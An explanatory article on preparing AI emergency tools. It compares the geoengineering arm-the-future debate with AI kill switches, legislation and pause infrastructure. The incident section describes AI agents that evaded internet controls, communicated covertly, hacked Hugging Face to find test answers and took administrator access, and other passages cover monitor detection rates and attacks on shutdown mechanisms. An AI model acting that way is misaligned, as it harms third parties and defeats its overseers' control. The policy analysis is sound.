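# Preparing emergency tools for AI crises: the arm-the-future argument and its moral hazards

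## What is the arm-the-future argument?

Emergency tools for artificial intelligence (AI) are technical, legal or institutional means that governments and companies prepare in advance for stopping or limiting AI. There are three main kinds. Shutdown infrastructure is the equipment, procedures and legal powers needed to stop AI systems that are already running. Pause capacity is the ability to halt the development of more powerful AI and to verify that others have halted too. A conditional commitment is a promise to take a specified measure, such as stopping the training of a model, if AI reaches a specified level of danger.

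Emergency tools for AI are drastic measures for a crisis that may never come, and that safety work, regulation or slower development might prevent. This raises the question of whether preparing them is wise and defensible. Climate policy offers a close precedent. Since 2006, scientists and philosophers have argued about whether to research solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, so that a later generation has it as a last resort. The case for doing so is called the arm-the-future argument. Its core claim is that people should develop a bad option now because, in a future catastrophe, others may need it to avoid something worse and could not create it in time.

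The name comes from a critic of the argument, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. In *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010), he set the argument out step by step to show that it is much less decisive than it looks. Some advocates of AI emergency tools now reason along similar lines, so it helps to see the original argument and the objections to it first.

### Solar geoengineering and termination shock

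The method puts sulphate particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. In *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006), the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen described how it might work. Balloons or artillery would carry sulphur compounds up, where the compounds would burn to form sulphur dioxide. Reactions in the air would then turn the gas into particles less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, which would scatter some sunlight back into space.

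Volcanoes already cool the Earth this way. Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, put about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere in June 1991, and the Earth's surface cooled by an average of 0.5 °C in the following year. Particles stay up there for one to two years, compared with about a week lower in the atmosphere, so a fairly small quantity has a large effect.

Crutzen used the eruption to estimate how much sulphur would be needed. Each million tonnes held in the stratosphere offsets roughly 0.75 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, so cancelling it takes 4 ÷ 0.75, or about 5.3 million tonnes, kept there continuously. Since the particles fall out after a year or two, somebody would have to inject between 2.7 and 5.3 million tonnes every year. At Crutzen's price of $25 billion per million tonnes,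 based on figures from 1992, this would cost roughly $65–130 billion a year. That is far less than the cost of rebuilding the world's energy supply, and the low price is much of the attraction. Gardiner compares relying on this figure to deciding whether to have brain surgery by the price of the knife, because it covers delivery and leaves out the particles' effects once they are in the stratosphere.

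Sulphate injection doesn't remove carbon dioxide, which keeps building up and making the oceans more acidic while the particles mask its effect on temperature. This creates a danger that climate scientists call termination shock. Suppose that sulphate masks three degrees of warming that built up over sixty years, and then a war or a political collapse stops the flights. The particles are gone within a couple of years, but the carbon dioxide is still there, and the masked warming arrives far faster than it would have without the intervention. Gardiner notes that the masked warming in these scenarios is 2–6 °C, about as large as the catastrophe the scheme is supposed to prevent, and that its speed would probably make it worse. Many scientists therefore think that a world that has been injecting sulphate for some time is in effect committed to continuing indefinitely.

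Crutzen's article, by contrast, presents quick reversal as an advantage: if bad side effects appeared, operators could stop, and the atmosphere would return to its earlier state within a few years. The particles would clear that quickly, but the climate would recover only if the injections had been brief or greenhouse gas levels had stopped rising in the meantime. *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering* (Betz and Cacean 2012), a study commissioned by the German research ministry, reports a proposal in which deep emission cuts and machines that take carbon out of the air would allow the injections to end within about a decade. But the arm-the-future argument assumes that the world has failed to cut emissions, which is the case where stopping is most dangerous.

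The idea goes back at least to the 1970s, but Crutzen's Nobel Prize and standing made it respectable to discuss. The article began with the dilemma that sulphur pollution near the ground contributes to more than 500,000 early deaths a year but also cools the planet, so cleaning the air speeds up warming. Crutzen called cutting greenhouse gases "by far the preferred way" out, but judged attempts so far "grossly unsuccessful". The article asked for research into the alternative and warned against using it to justify inadequate climate policy.

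### The argument in nine steps

People defend geoengineering on different grounds, which affect how they would use it. Clive Hamilton's *Ethical anxieties about geoengineering* (2012) distinguishes three. Some people want to buy time while clean energy gets cheaper, and would start as soon as the technology is ready. Others think geoengineering is the best option if it costs less than mitigation (cutting emissions), and would continue it indefinitely. A third group wants the tools ready for an emergency, to be used only when necessary and only for as long as the emergency lasts. They see geoengineering as a necessary evil and mitigation as still essential. Gardiner's reconstruction covers the emergency argument, specifically for sulphate injection. Its steps divide fairly well into claims of fact and claims of value, though Gardiner does not label them by type.

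| Step | Claim | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mitigation is by far the best way to deal with climate change. | Moral, resting on facts about the alternatives |
| 2 | The world has made little progress on it in the past fifteen years or so. | Factual |
| 3 | There is little reason to expect better in the near future. | Factual (a forecast) |
| 4 | Without very substantial progress soon, people may at some point, probably fifty or more years away, face a choice between climate catastrophe and geoengineering. | Factual (a forecast) |
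| 5 | Both are bad. | Moral |
| 6 | Geoengineering is less bad. | Moral, resting on facts about side effects |
| 7 | So people who have to choose should choose geoengineering. | Moral, inferred from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Unless serious research begins soon, they will not have that choice. | Factual |
| 9 | So serious research should begin now. | Moral conclusion |

The argument's conclusion is about research. None of the nine steps permits injecting sulphate today, and in step 7 injection is recommended only in a situation that has not arisen. This limit is a large part of the argument's appeal, because even someone who intensely dislikes geoengineering can accept every step.

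Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, proposed that scientists should study and publish freely but agree not to test or deploy anything. Gardiner doubts that this line between research and use would hold. Large projects create institutions whose purpose is to complete them, people want to justify money already spent, and a published method is available to any government.

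The factual support for step 2 is stronger than for step 8. Step 2 was well supported when Gardiner wrote, because global carbon emissions had risen by almost thirty per cent between 1990 and 2005. For step 8, BioEd Online's *Should we flood air with sulphur* reports Crutzen's 2006 estimate that the method needed twenty years of intensive international research. If the choice is fifty years away and the research takes twenty, the research could wait thirty years, so "now" needs further support, such as a real chance that the catastrophe comes early. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Gardiner cites, also doubted the value of early preparation, because fifty years of technological change might make today's work worthless.

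There is also a gap between steps 7 and 9. Even if people should choose something in an emergency, it doesn't follow that anyone should prepare it beforehand. Betz and Cacean fill this gap in their own reconstruction. In their version, if people may find themselves in a situation where they ought to use a technology, it should be ready, unless a weightier moral reason counts against having it ready. This creates a duty to do research only if the side effects of the research are negligible compared with the benefit of being ready, and there is no better way to become ready. Most objections to geoengineering research attack one of these added conditions, which Gardiner's nine steps leave unstated.

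An example from the unabridged version of Gardiner's chapter, preserved in the teaching outline *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering (=GE) Really the Lesser Evil?*, shows why the gap matters. Even if torture would be justified as the only way to stop a terrorist from destroying a city with a nuclear bomb, it doesn't follow that a government should start researching torture and training torturers in case that day comes. Employing torturers does harm whether or not such a threat ever arises. The strength of the analogy depends on whether geoengineering research does comparable harm in the meantime, but it does show that going from "use it then" to "prepare it now" needs an argument.

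Betz and Cacean also show that step 6 depends heavily on a rule for deciding under ignorance. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes of a geoengineered climate or an extreme greenhouse climate. Their version therefore uses a precautionary rule: where probabilities are missing and some outcomes are catastrophic, choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. If the worst case with sulphate is milder than the worst case without it, the rule favours sulphate. Critics reply that the worst case with sulphate might be an even worse climate, in which case the same rule forbids it. The argument's conclusion therefore depends largely on whether research can rule that outcome out. Some scientists think it cannot, because only tests close to the scale of full deployment would show how the climate responds. If they are right, a generation could inherit a finished technology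 and still not know whether using it was the lesser evil.

### Gardiner's challenges

Among the difficulties that Gardiner raises for the argument from within, three matter most here.

One question is whether the imagined nightmare is the relevant emergency. Anybody can make a bad policy look acceptable by stipulating a situation in which the only alternative is worse. Gardiner asks how likely that situation is, whether the choice would be between just two evils, and whether the lesser evil is still lesser when all the effects are counted. The argument also treats the probability of the nightmare as unaffected by what researchers do today. If a research programme makes governments less willing to cut emissions, it helps bring about the emergency used to justify it.

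The next challenge is that other preparations may be better than geoengineering research. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull the child out without stopping to ask who left the gate open. In the arm-the-future argument, however, nobody is in the water yet, so it makes sense to ask how accidents happen, and a low wall around the pond may be the best preparation. Gardiner's climate equivalent of the wall is a crash programme to produce very cheap clean energy. In case prevention fails, we could also leave the future things other than sulphate, such as a stockpile of solar panels for rapid deployment or an international programme for climate refugees. The argument works only if geoengineering research is better than these options or at least belongs alongside them, and its nine steps include no such comparison.

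The last of the three is about liability. People alive now are failing to cut emissions, but most of those who may have to choose geoengineering as a result are not yet born. Preparing for an emergency is morally different when one's own failure will cause it, and Gardiner thinks that those who cause it owe the victims much more than a research programme.

In *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm* (2013), a reply to critics, Gardiner later added that the argument is inconsistent. Its proponents take geoengineering seriously only because politics has failed to deliver mitigation, but then they ignore politics. A defensible scheme would need global agreement, compensation for countries whose rainfall suffers, and a plan for stopping. These are about as demanding as emission cuts, so the same inertia should block them. The scheme that gets adopted might be a cheap one with none of these safeguards.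 Gardiner calls this the paradox of political inertia.

Gardiner concludes that the argument leaves too much open to settle the matter alone, which seems fair. His objections do not prove that the research is wrong, and he does not claim they do. A defender can answer most of them by asking for research, mitigation and compensation together, but that proposal is more demanding than the one that seemed irresistible, and it needs its own justification.

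### Moral hazard, moral corruption and the presumed emergency

Three broader objections run through this debate, and writers often blur them together.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or do less to prevent harm, because a backup exists or is believed to exist. The term comes from insurance, where a fully insured driver may park less carefully. In climate policy, a government might delay a planned closure of its coal plants because ministers now expect sulphate to hold temperatures down. Betz and Cacean list several ways research could weaken mitigation: excitement about a technical fix could reduce the will to take painful measures, research money could strengthen lobbies that oppose emission cuts, and the work could use up funds and attention that mitigation needs. Only the first is strictly moral hazard, since the others could weaken mitigation even if nobody felt safer.

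Gardiner uses "moral corruption" to mean bending moral reasoning to serve one's own interests, especially to excuse passing burdens to others. Gardiner thinks climate change invites such corruption because it combines three difficulties: causes and effects are spread across countries, with the poorest the most exposed; much of the harm falls on later generations, who cannot complain; and moral theory is weak on these questions, so bad arguments are hard to expose. Gardiner's example is the modest research programme. The present generation spends a few million dollars on a technology whose risks it will probably never face, and enjoys feeling that it has made a serious sacrifice for its descendants. Gardiner mainly accuses the governments and publics who accept the argument, and explains in the 2013 reply that the scientists who make it may be entirely sincere. The reply also describes a symptom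 called "creative myopia", in which someone cites a weighty moral reason for a policy after ruling out, for less creditable motives, other policies that the same reason supports more strongly. Concern for future people, for example, is a reason to research sulphate but a much better reason to burn less coal.

The presumed-emergency objection is that preparing for an emergency takes for granted a crisis that could still be prevented, and makes it easier to declare one. Gardiner makes both points in the 2010 chapter, though not under that label. The first is made through a parody in which climate change may bring chaos, and a family might then have to fight or starve. Fighting is less bad, but the family will not be able to fight unless it trains now, so it should take the children out of school and build a fortified camp. Each step copies one in the arm-the-future argument, yet a family that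 did this while the crisis was still avoidable would be evading its responsibilities. Gardiner also observes that people claim to be in an emergency partly to escape the usual moral rules, which is why despots like to declare them. Crutzen's article offers a possible climate example, suggesting that sulphate might be used if the world warms by more than 2 °C, or by more than 0.2 °C in a decade. If the equipment were ready, a government could treat passing such a threshold as the emergency itself, rather than as a measurement that calls for a decision.

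The objections are distinct, as three hypothetical cases show. Suppose a government funds a sulphate programme and then relaxes its emission targets because it feels safer. That is moral hazard, and it doesn't require bad faith. Suppose instead that the targets were weak from the start and stay the same, but ministers now cite the programme as proof that they have done their duty. This is moral corruption in Gardiner's sense, but not moral hazard, because the programme hasn't changed emissions. Or suppose the government cuts emissions as fast as it can, but its planners write procedures that launch the aircraft at 2 °C without asking what else might work by then. Only the presumed-emergency objection applies to that case.

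Moral hazard and moral corruption can be hard to tell apart in real cases. In 2006, in remarks carried by BioEd Online, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt warned that people who do not want to do anything about greenhouse gases would seize on Crutzen's idea as an excuse. His warning is closer to one about moral corruption, though it is usually read as one about moral hazard. People who never meant to cut emissions cannot cut them less because a backup has appeared, but the backup gives them a respectable excuse. A survey that found no change in their behaviour would not address that concern.

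## How would dangerous AI systems be shut down in an emergency?

The simplest means of stopping an AI system already exist, unlike the equipment for injecting sulphate into the stratosphere, which nobody has yet built. When a company runs a model on its own servers, its staff can cut the power or disconnect the network. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible. Most of the preparation concerns noticing the danger, finding out where the system is running, reaching whoever can stop it, and keeping essential services going without it.

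### Five places to stop an AI system

The term "kill switch", which politicians often use for shutdown infrastructure, misleadingly compares it to the emergency stop on a factory machine. An AI system consists of several layers of equipment and software, often with different owners. At the centre is a model, a very large file of numbers called weights. Running the model to produce output is called inference. An AI agent is a model connected to software that carries out its output as commands, such as opening a file or logging in to a website, and feeds the results back to the model for the next step.

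An agent breaking into a computer in another country may depend, at each step, on inference in the developer's data centre. If so, stopping inference there stops the agent. But programs the agent has already installed elsewhere will keep running, and so will any copy of the model on someone else's machines.

Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sort the methods of shutdown by level, from hardware up to the software through which a system acts online. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", meaning someone with the technical control to carry out a shutdown, who may not be the model's developer. Each level also allows both narrow and broad actions. Five levels matter most here:

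| Level | Who usually controls it | Narrow action | Broad action | What else the broad action stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The operator of the machine | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect thousands of chips | Other work running on those chips |
| Data centre | The building's operator, often a cloud company | Isolate a few servers | Cut power to the whole site | Every other customer's websites and records |
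| Network | Internet and cloud providers, or the owner of the system under attack | Block one internet address | Cut off many addresses | Unrelated traffic |
| Model service | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Disable one ability | Withdraw the model | Every customer's use of it |
| User account | The company that sells access | Suspend one user | Suspend a whole organisation | That organisation's legitimate work |

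How much to shut down depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an account or an internet address may be enough. If an agent has escaped its test environment without the developer noticing, organisations that have never worked together may need to take several broader actions at once. Narrow actions also require better information, so good records reduce the damage that a shutdown does. A developer that knows which model is involved in an attack but can't trace the attack to an account may have to withdraw the model from everybody instead of suspending one user.

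### One incident, from alert to verified stop

Suppose a haulage firm uses an AI agent to reorganise its delivery schedules. The agent needs figures from a supplier's database but has no permission to read them, so it starts breaking into the supplier's servers.

The developer's monitoring software flags the commands and pages an engineer, who must first decide whether the alert is real. The engineer finds no sign that the haulage firm hired the agent to test the supplier's security with the supplier's consent, and turns to the questions that Feldgoise and colleagues recommend settling before any shutdown order, including where the incident is coming from. The activity in the logs appears to come from a single customer account, but the engineer also sees that the agent has rented a server from another cloud company and left a program running there.

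Next, the engineer looks for the least disruptive combination of actions that will end the attack. Suspending the account stops the agent without affecting other customers. It doesn't stop the program on the rented server, which the developer doesn't control, so someone has to reach the cloud company's security desk. The cloud company disconnects the server and preserves its disk for investigators, while the supplier replaces the passwords that the agent obtained.

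The responders then have to check that the agent has stopped. The developer checks that the account is making no more requests, the cloud company checks for traffic from the server, and the supplier watches for new logins. If another login appears an hour later, the shutdown has failed, and the developer may have to withdraw the model from all customers until it finds the source. Once the attack is over, somebody has to decide when the agent may run again.

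Most of the delay in shutting down a dangerous AI system comes from judging the alert and finding the right people, rather than from operating a switch. Both steps go faster if companies have agreed on procedures beforehand. Refineries and chemical plants have systems that automatically halt a process when instruments detect a hazardous condition. Automatic shutdown is harder with AI because the same command can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate security test in another.

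### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform stores and shares AI models and data. This happened during internal tests of the models' hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents ran mainly on an unreleased research model. Without being told to, they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated with each other without permission, entered Hugging Face's systems largely to look for answers to the test, and obtained some private data.

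OpenAI missed an early opportunity to intervene. One of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant those signs were. Staff repaired the affected service and restarted the tests. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July.

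Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was at risk. An alert inside OpenAI went off on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests that day. On 20 July they connected the activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI publicly took responsibility.

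OpenAI stopped the agents fairly quickly once it knew about them, but nobody there found out until eight days after the intrusion began. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained to OpenAI that it had apparently failed to detect and disrupt the activity in real time. The company already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it knew about the incident before running them on the old records.

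### How companies would stop their own models

OpenAI has since adopted clearer emergency rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. When the monitoring software detects dangerous behaviour, it pages researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is therefore the default when they are unsure.

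Thirty minutes is still a long time for software. During the July incident, one agent gave another a six-minute deadline. Goryachev (2026) points out in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that the half hour covers only checking an alert, and that OpenAI has given no figure for the whole process from alert to stopped agent. The company eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases, which would save time but remove the person who might recognise a false alarm.

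The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Outsiders have limited means of checking how well the procedures work. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, independently investigated the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI did not give members of Congress the logs they requested. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar called the company's response insufficient.

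Other companies are working on different parts of the problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a tool from the software company Salesforce that lets a customer halt a single request, an agent or an entire company account, and block the credentials the agent needs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has concentrated on whether monitoring can detect sabotage at all. In a test reported alongside an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the company ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed half of the 40 in all ten. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so the result does not give a detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour, but it suggests that a company with an excellent off switch could still fail to recognise when to use it.

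### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to be able to shut their models down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to change that on 23 July 2026. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion when they announced the bill, but Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

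The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that operates an AI system and offers it to others, for instance as an online service, if the system's development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold. Each year, the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would update the definitions of covered companies and systems.

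These companies would have to be able to stop inference, end all user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The bill defines four types of incident:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
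- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these requires deaths or economic damage, so the government could act before serious harm occurred. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, would determine that an incident had happened and could order a proportionate response. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or technical data. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also challenge the order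 in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Penalties run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, including by disobeying an order. The maximum fine for an emergency violation comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more than that from a model would lose more by obeying a long shutdown order than by paying the fine, although the Attorney General could also take it to court. Vermeer says in Hall's article that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even when building one is easy, because stopping is costly and competitors may continue.

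The definitions also leave it unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Covered incidents exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the intrusion began in a test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents entered another company's servers, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and the main model involved was internal. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had released, also took part, so an order might have covered those agents. CISA could address internal models when it updates the definitions, but it could not change the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to clarify the testing exclusion.

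The bill was still in committee in mid-September and had not become law by early December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Other bills, California and the United Kingdom

Other proposals in Congress deal with different stages of an incident. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, licensed outside organisations would assess the safety plans and risk monitoring of very large developers. This is more prevention than emergency preparation, and it could cover mistakes that a shutdown order would come too late to correct. Feldgoise and colleagues also list a Senate bill, S. 5417,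 and a House bill from Representative Tom Kean among the kill-switch proposals. None of these had become law by early December.

California has moved faster, though it has not yet created a shutdown power. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up recent AI oversight laws and advance work on a kill switch. The order revived part of a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The recommendations followed on 18 November. They include letting state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026). In early December these were still recommendations.

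Alex Sobel, a backbench Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with the backing of 11 MPs. TechRound reports that it would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down if AI posed a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life. Operators would receive notice where possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. The government had not accepted the amendment by May 2026.

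A power to shut down data centres could stop a stolen copy of a model without the developer's help, but closing a whole site would also cut off its other users. The British amendment also provides for emergency exercises, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act. These seem worth having because, as Goryachev points out, nobody can be sure that an untested shutdown plan will work. A developer may discover only during a drill that none of its staff know whom to call at the cloud company.

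Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model on the EU market (The Next Web, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). The EU law may not cover a model that a company has never released, which is also a weakness of the American bill.

### Could the switch itself be attacked?

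CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, argues that a compulsory off switch is a weakness built in on purpose. The US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government a way to read them. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw in the access system. The article predicts similar problems with an AI off switch. Once banks, power grids and water systems rely on AI agents, an attacker who gained control of the switch could disable them all at once. Foreign governments might also avoid American models for fear that Washington would turn them off.

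The article acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since the Clipper chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. The Clipper chip also gave the government its own means of access, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act the government would order the company to act and the company's staff would carry out the order. A company that hosts its own model can already turn it off, so the bill would mostly formalise an existing power.

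The objection is more persuasive against particular designs. An attacker could impersonate an official and send a false order, or trigger alerts until an automatic system shut itself down. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would make both attacks harder but would also slow the response to a real emergency. Controls built into chips would create a larger target, since an attacker who compromised one authority might be able to disable hardware in many places.

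Another opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opens with an AI system that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock its operators out. It dismisses such scenarios as science fiction and a poor basis for policy. The air traffic attack is still fiction, but the July incident makes the lockout harder to dismiss. Agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal computing clusters, although staff could still stop the tests. The risk of a lockout is a reason to design a shutdown switch carefully rather than go without one. The controls need to be on equipment that the agents cannot reach, with a physical cutoff in reserve.

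The bill's sponsors answer the broader criticism by arguing that control will help American AI to spread. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a supporter, as saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Customers may well prefer a system that can be stopped, but this does not show that the shutdown mechanism would be secure. The press release also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported guaranteed shutdown capability, which is evidence of the bill's popularity but little evidence of its technical merits.

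### What happens to people who depend on the system?

Shutting a model down could do serious harm even if no attacker interferes. A hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations may no longer have enough staff who know how to do it by hand. Shutdowns become more harmful as AI spreads, because people come to depend on the systems that would be stopped. This differs from sulphate injection, which is dangerous to stop because the world comes to depend on the emergency tool itself.

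The sponsors' main answer is a graduated response. Under the bill, CISA must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one of its abilities, or move essential work to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. These measures are sensible, but the bill doesn't require anyone to maintain a backup, and an earlier version may share the fault that caused the emergency. A narrow order can also have broad effects. In June 2026, a US order restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so every user lost access (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

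### Copies and open-weight models

All the methods that work through the developer depend on the developer still controlling the model. If someone steals the weights, suspending the original service does not stop the stolen copy. Open-weight models present the same problem because anyone can download them. Thousands of people may hold copies that no company can recall. The AI Kill Switch Act largely does not address this problem, because it covers companies that provide access through a hosted service or something similar. CISA would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions, but it could not retrieve files that people have already downloaded.

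A government could still shut down a copy of an AI system in a data centre that it can find and has legal power over. Finding every copy is much harder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence, because an "off" signal can't reliably reach hidden chips that have no internet connection. Chips already in use would not have this feature.

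Lieu argues for acting anyway because of the danger closed models pose now. In an August interview reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu in *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said that advanced closed-weight models, which developers keep on servers under their control, were already hacking other companies without authorisation. This is a good reason to require an off switch for those models, even though the requirement wouldn't reach others. But OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match the capabilities seen in July. Once they do, an off switch will still protect people from a closed model's failures, but anyone with enough hardware will be able to run a comparable model that no developer can turn off.

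## What would it take to be able to pause AI development?

A pause in AI development stops work on more powerful models, but existing ones can keep running. It differs from a shutdown, which stops an AI system from acting but leaves its developer free to train a stronger one. OpenAI needed a shutdown when its agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. If it had instead concluded that its next model would be too dangerous to control, shutting down the current one would not have helped.

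A single company can pause by not starting a training run. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident forced the company to pause its model training. But competitors can carry on, and a company that fears losing its lead has a strong reason to restart. A lasting pause therefore requires every developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to stop, and each needs some way to check that the others have stopped. This is harder than checking a shutdown, because engineers can see an agent's network traffic stop, but a secret training run may look much like any other work in a large data centre.

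It is also unclear which activities a pause would have to stop. Developers begin with pretraining, a long stage in which thousands of chips adjust a new model's weights using huge amounts of text and other data. Post-training then improves the model, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems. Researchers also find methods that produce a stronger model with the same chips, increasingly with help from existing models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats limits on training, post-training and inference (running a trained model) as separate capacities. If a dangerous model already exists, a ban on new training comes too late, and governments would have to restrict how people use the model.

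### MIRI's Off Switch

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. MIRI uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments restrict dangerous AI internationally. The name is a little misleading, since most of this infrastructure is for finding and monitoring computer chips. Governments would build it first and decide separately whether to order a halt.

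It helps to decide whether to build the infrastructure for a pause separately from whether to pause, because countries that disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree to count chips, and counting them takes longer than deciding to stop. But the infrastructure also creates risks. Inspectors may learn commercial or military secrets even if there is never a pause, and a government that can stop AI research might do so for bad reasons. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would take much more invasive measures and might not be possible.

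One plan, the "Last-minute Wake-up", covers a world in which leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm. Governments would deal with the immediate emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips. If the monitoring technology were ready, they could let harmless work continue. Otherwise, they might have to turn the chips off altogether, because nobody could tell permitted work from forbidden work.

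### What exists and what is missing

AI chips are the main point of control because they are physical objects and training a frontier model takes many of them. Suppose an agreement forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A site with 10,000 chips would reach the limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. A site with 1,000 chips would need more than three years. Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can therefore estimate what it could train, even before they look at what it is doing.

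Barnett and colleagues grade 35 measures by technological readiness. They give 15 the top grade, meaning that no technical obstacle remains, and another 12 need significant effort. The remaining eight lack even a working prototype. The top grade doesn't mean that any government has put the measure into practice. The main examples are:

| Requirement | No technical obstacle | Significant effort needed | No working prototype |
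|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Shipment records, site inspections | Moving chips into a few declared data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Monitoring large sites | Cameras and resident inspectors, controls on a whole site | Deciding which sites to monitor | Monitors built into chips, tamper-resistant software |
| Limiting training and use | Limits on computing per training run | Limits based on a model's abilities, chips that can run models but not train them | Controls on consumer computers |
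| Controlling chip production | Spotting new factories, shutting factories down verifiably | Restricting equipment, inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
| Verifying compliance | Company reports, outside evaluations, whistleblowers, espionage | Auditors based inside companies | AI systems that act as auditors |

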